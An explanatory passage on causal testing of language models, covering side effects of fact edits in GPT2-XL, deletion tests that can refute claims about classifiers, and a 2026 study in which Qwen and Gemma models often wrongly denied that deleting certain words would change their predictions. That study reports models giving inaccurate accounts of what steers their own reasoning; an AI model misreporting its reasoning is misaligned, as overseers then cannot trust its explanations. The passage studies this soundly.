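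Researchers used the method to look for side effects of edits to a model. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another to make it place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They had the original model continue the first five words of 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, then worked out what the edited model would have written with the same randomness. Few of these sentences had anything to do with museums or koalas, so an ideal edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. Instead, the texts differed by about 10% to 15%, since a small difference in one token affects every token after it. These two edits were the most precise of those tested.

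In 75 sentences about the Louvre, the edit often failed. Of the altered model's counterfactuals, 54.6% mentioned Rome and the other 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The edit also changed unrelated details. In one sentence, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Removing words from a prompt can likewise change far more of the answer than the part the experimenter cares about, so the experimenter should compare complete answers and not just check for an expected phrase.

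### What the measurement can refute

A measured joint effect is still valid despite these limits. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, and the experimenter states the text, the positions replaced, the replacement and the score, the effect is exact and anyone with the same classifier can reproduce it. If the output is random, repeated measurements give an estimate with a known margin of error. Despite the problems with overdetermination, Mueller considers such tests the most practical way to study causes in neural networks, because researchers can control and inspect every part of the system.

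Exact facts about single texts are especially useful for refuting general claims. If a company says that its classifier ignores religion, one comment whose label changes from "acceptable" to "abusive" when "Christians" is replaced with "Muslims" disproves the claim. If someone says that a swear word was enough by itself to get a comment flagged, an experimenter can put the word in a friendly sentence and see whether the classifier flags that too.

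In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used deletions to check what models report about themselves. They tested four models from the Qwen and Gemma families on mathematics, general knowledge and questions that invite common misconceptions. They deleted one earlier word at a time from a model's written reasoning and recorded whether the model's most likely next word changed. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", which stayed at 12.1%, became the most likely next word.

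The researchers took each word whose deletion had changed a model's prediction and asked the same model whether deleting that word would change it. The Qwen models wrongly answered "no" in 31.3% to 79.7% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, and the Gemma models in 10.7% to 46.4%. These figures count only influences a model failed to report, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. They still show that a model's own account of which words matter is unreliable.

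A second test, on words in the prompt, is weaker evidence. It measured whether deleting a word changed the probability of the whole response, but the model was asked whether the deletion would change the response's claims or numbers. Deleting a word can change the phrasing without changing either, so some of the model's "no" answers may have been right. The instructions also told the model that common function words are almost always filler.

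An influential word can help or hurt a model's accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the single most influential prompt word, the smallest model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 72.3% to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number the model needed. When they instead suppressed the most influential of the words the model had called irrelevant, accuracy rose to 81.2%, a gain of 8.9 points. With sampled answers on 300 of the problems, the gain was 5.5 points.

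Suppressing one word at a time in a model's internal memory misses redundant words, and it can't be done on closed models because it requires access to that memory. Deleting several words from the prompt doesn't require that access. If a closed model cites three phrases to explain a decision, anyone can delete all three and ask again several times. If the decision stays the same, the phrases weren't necessary for it, though they might still have been sufficient.
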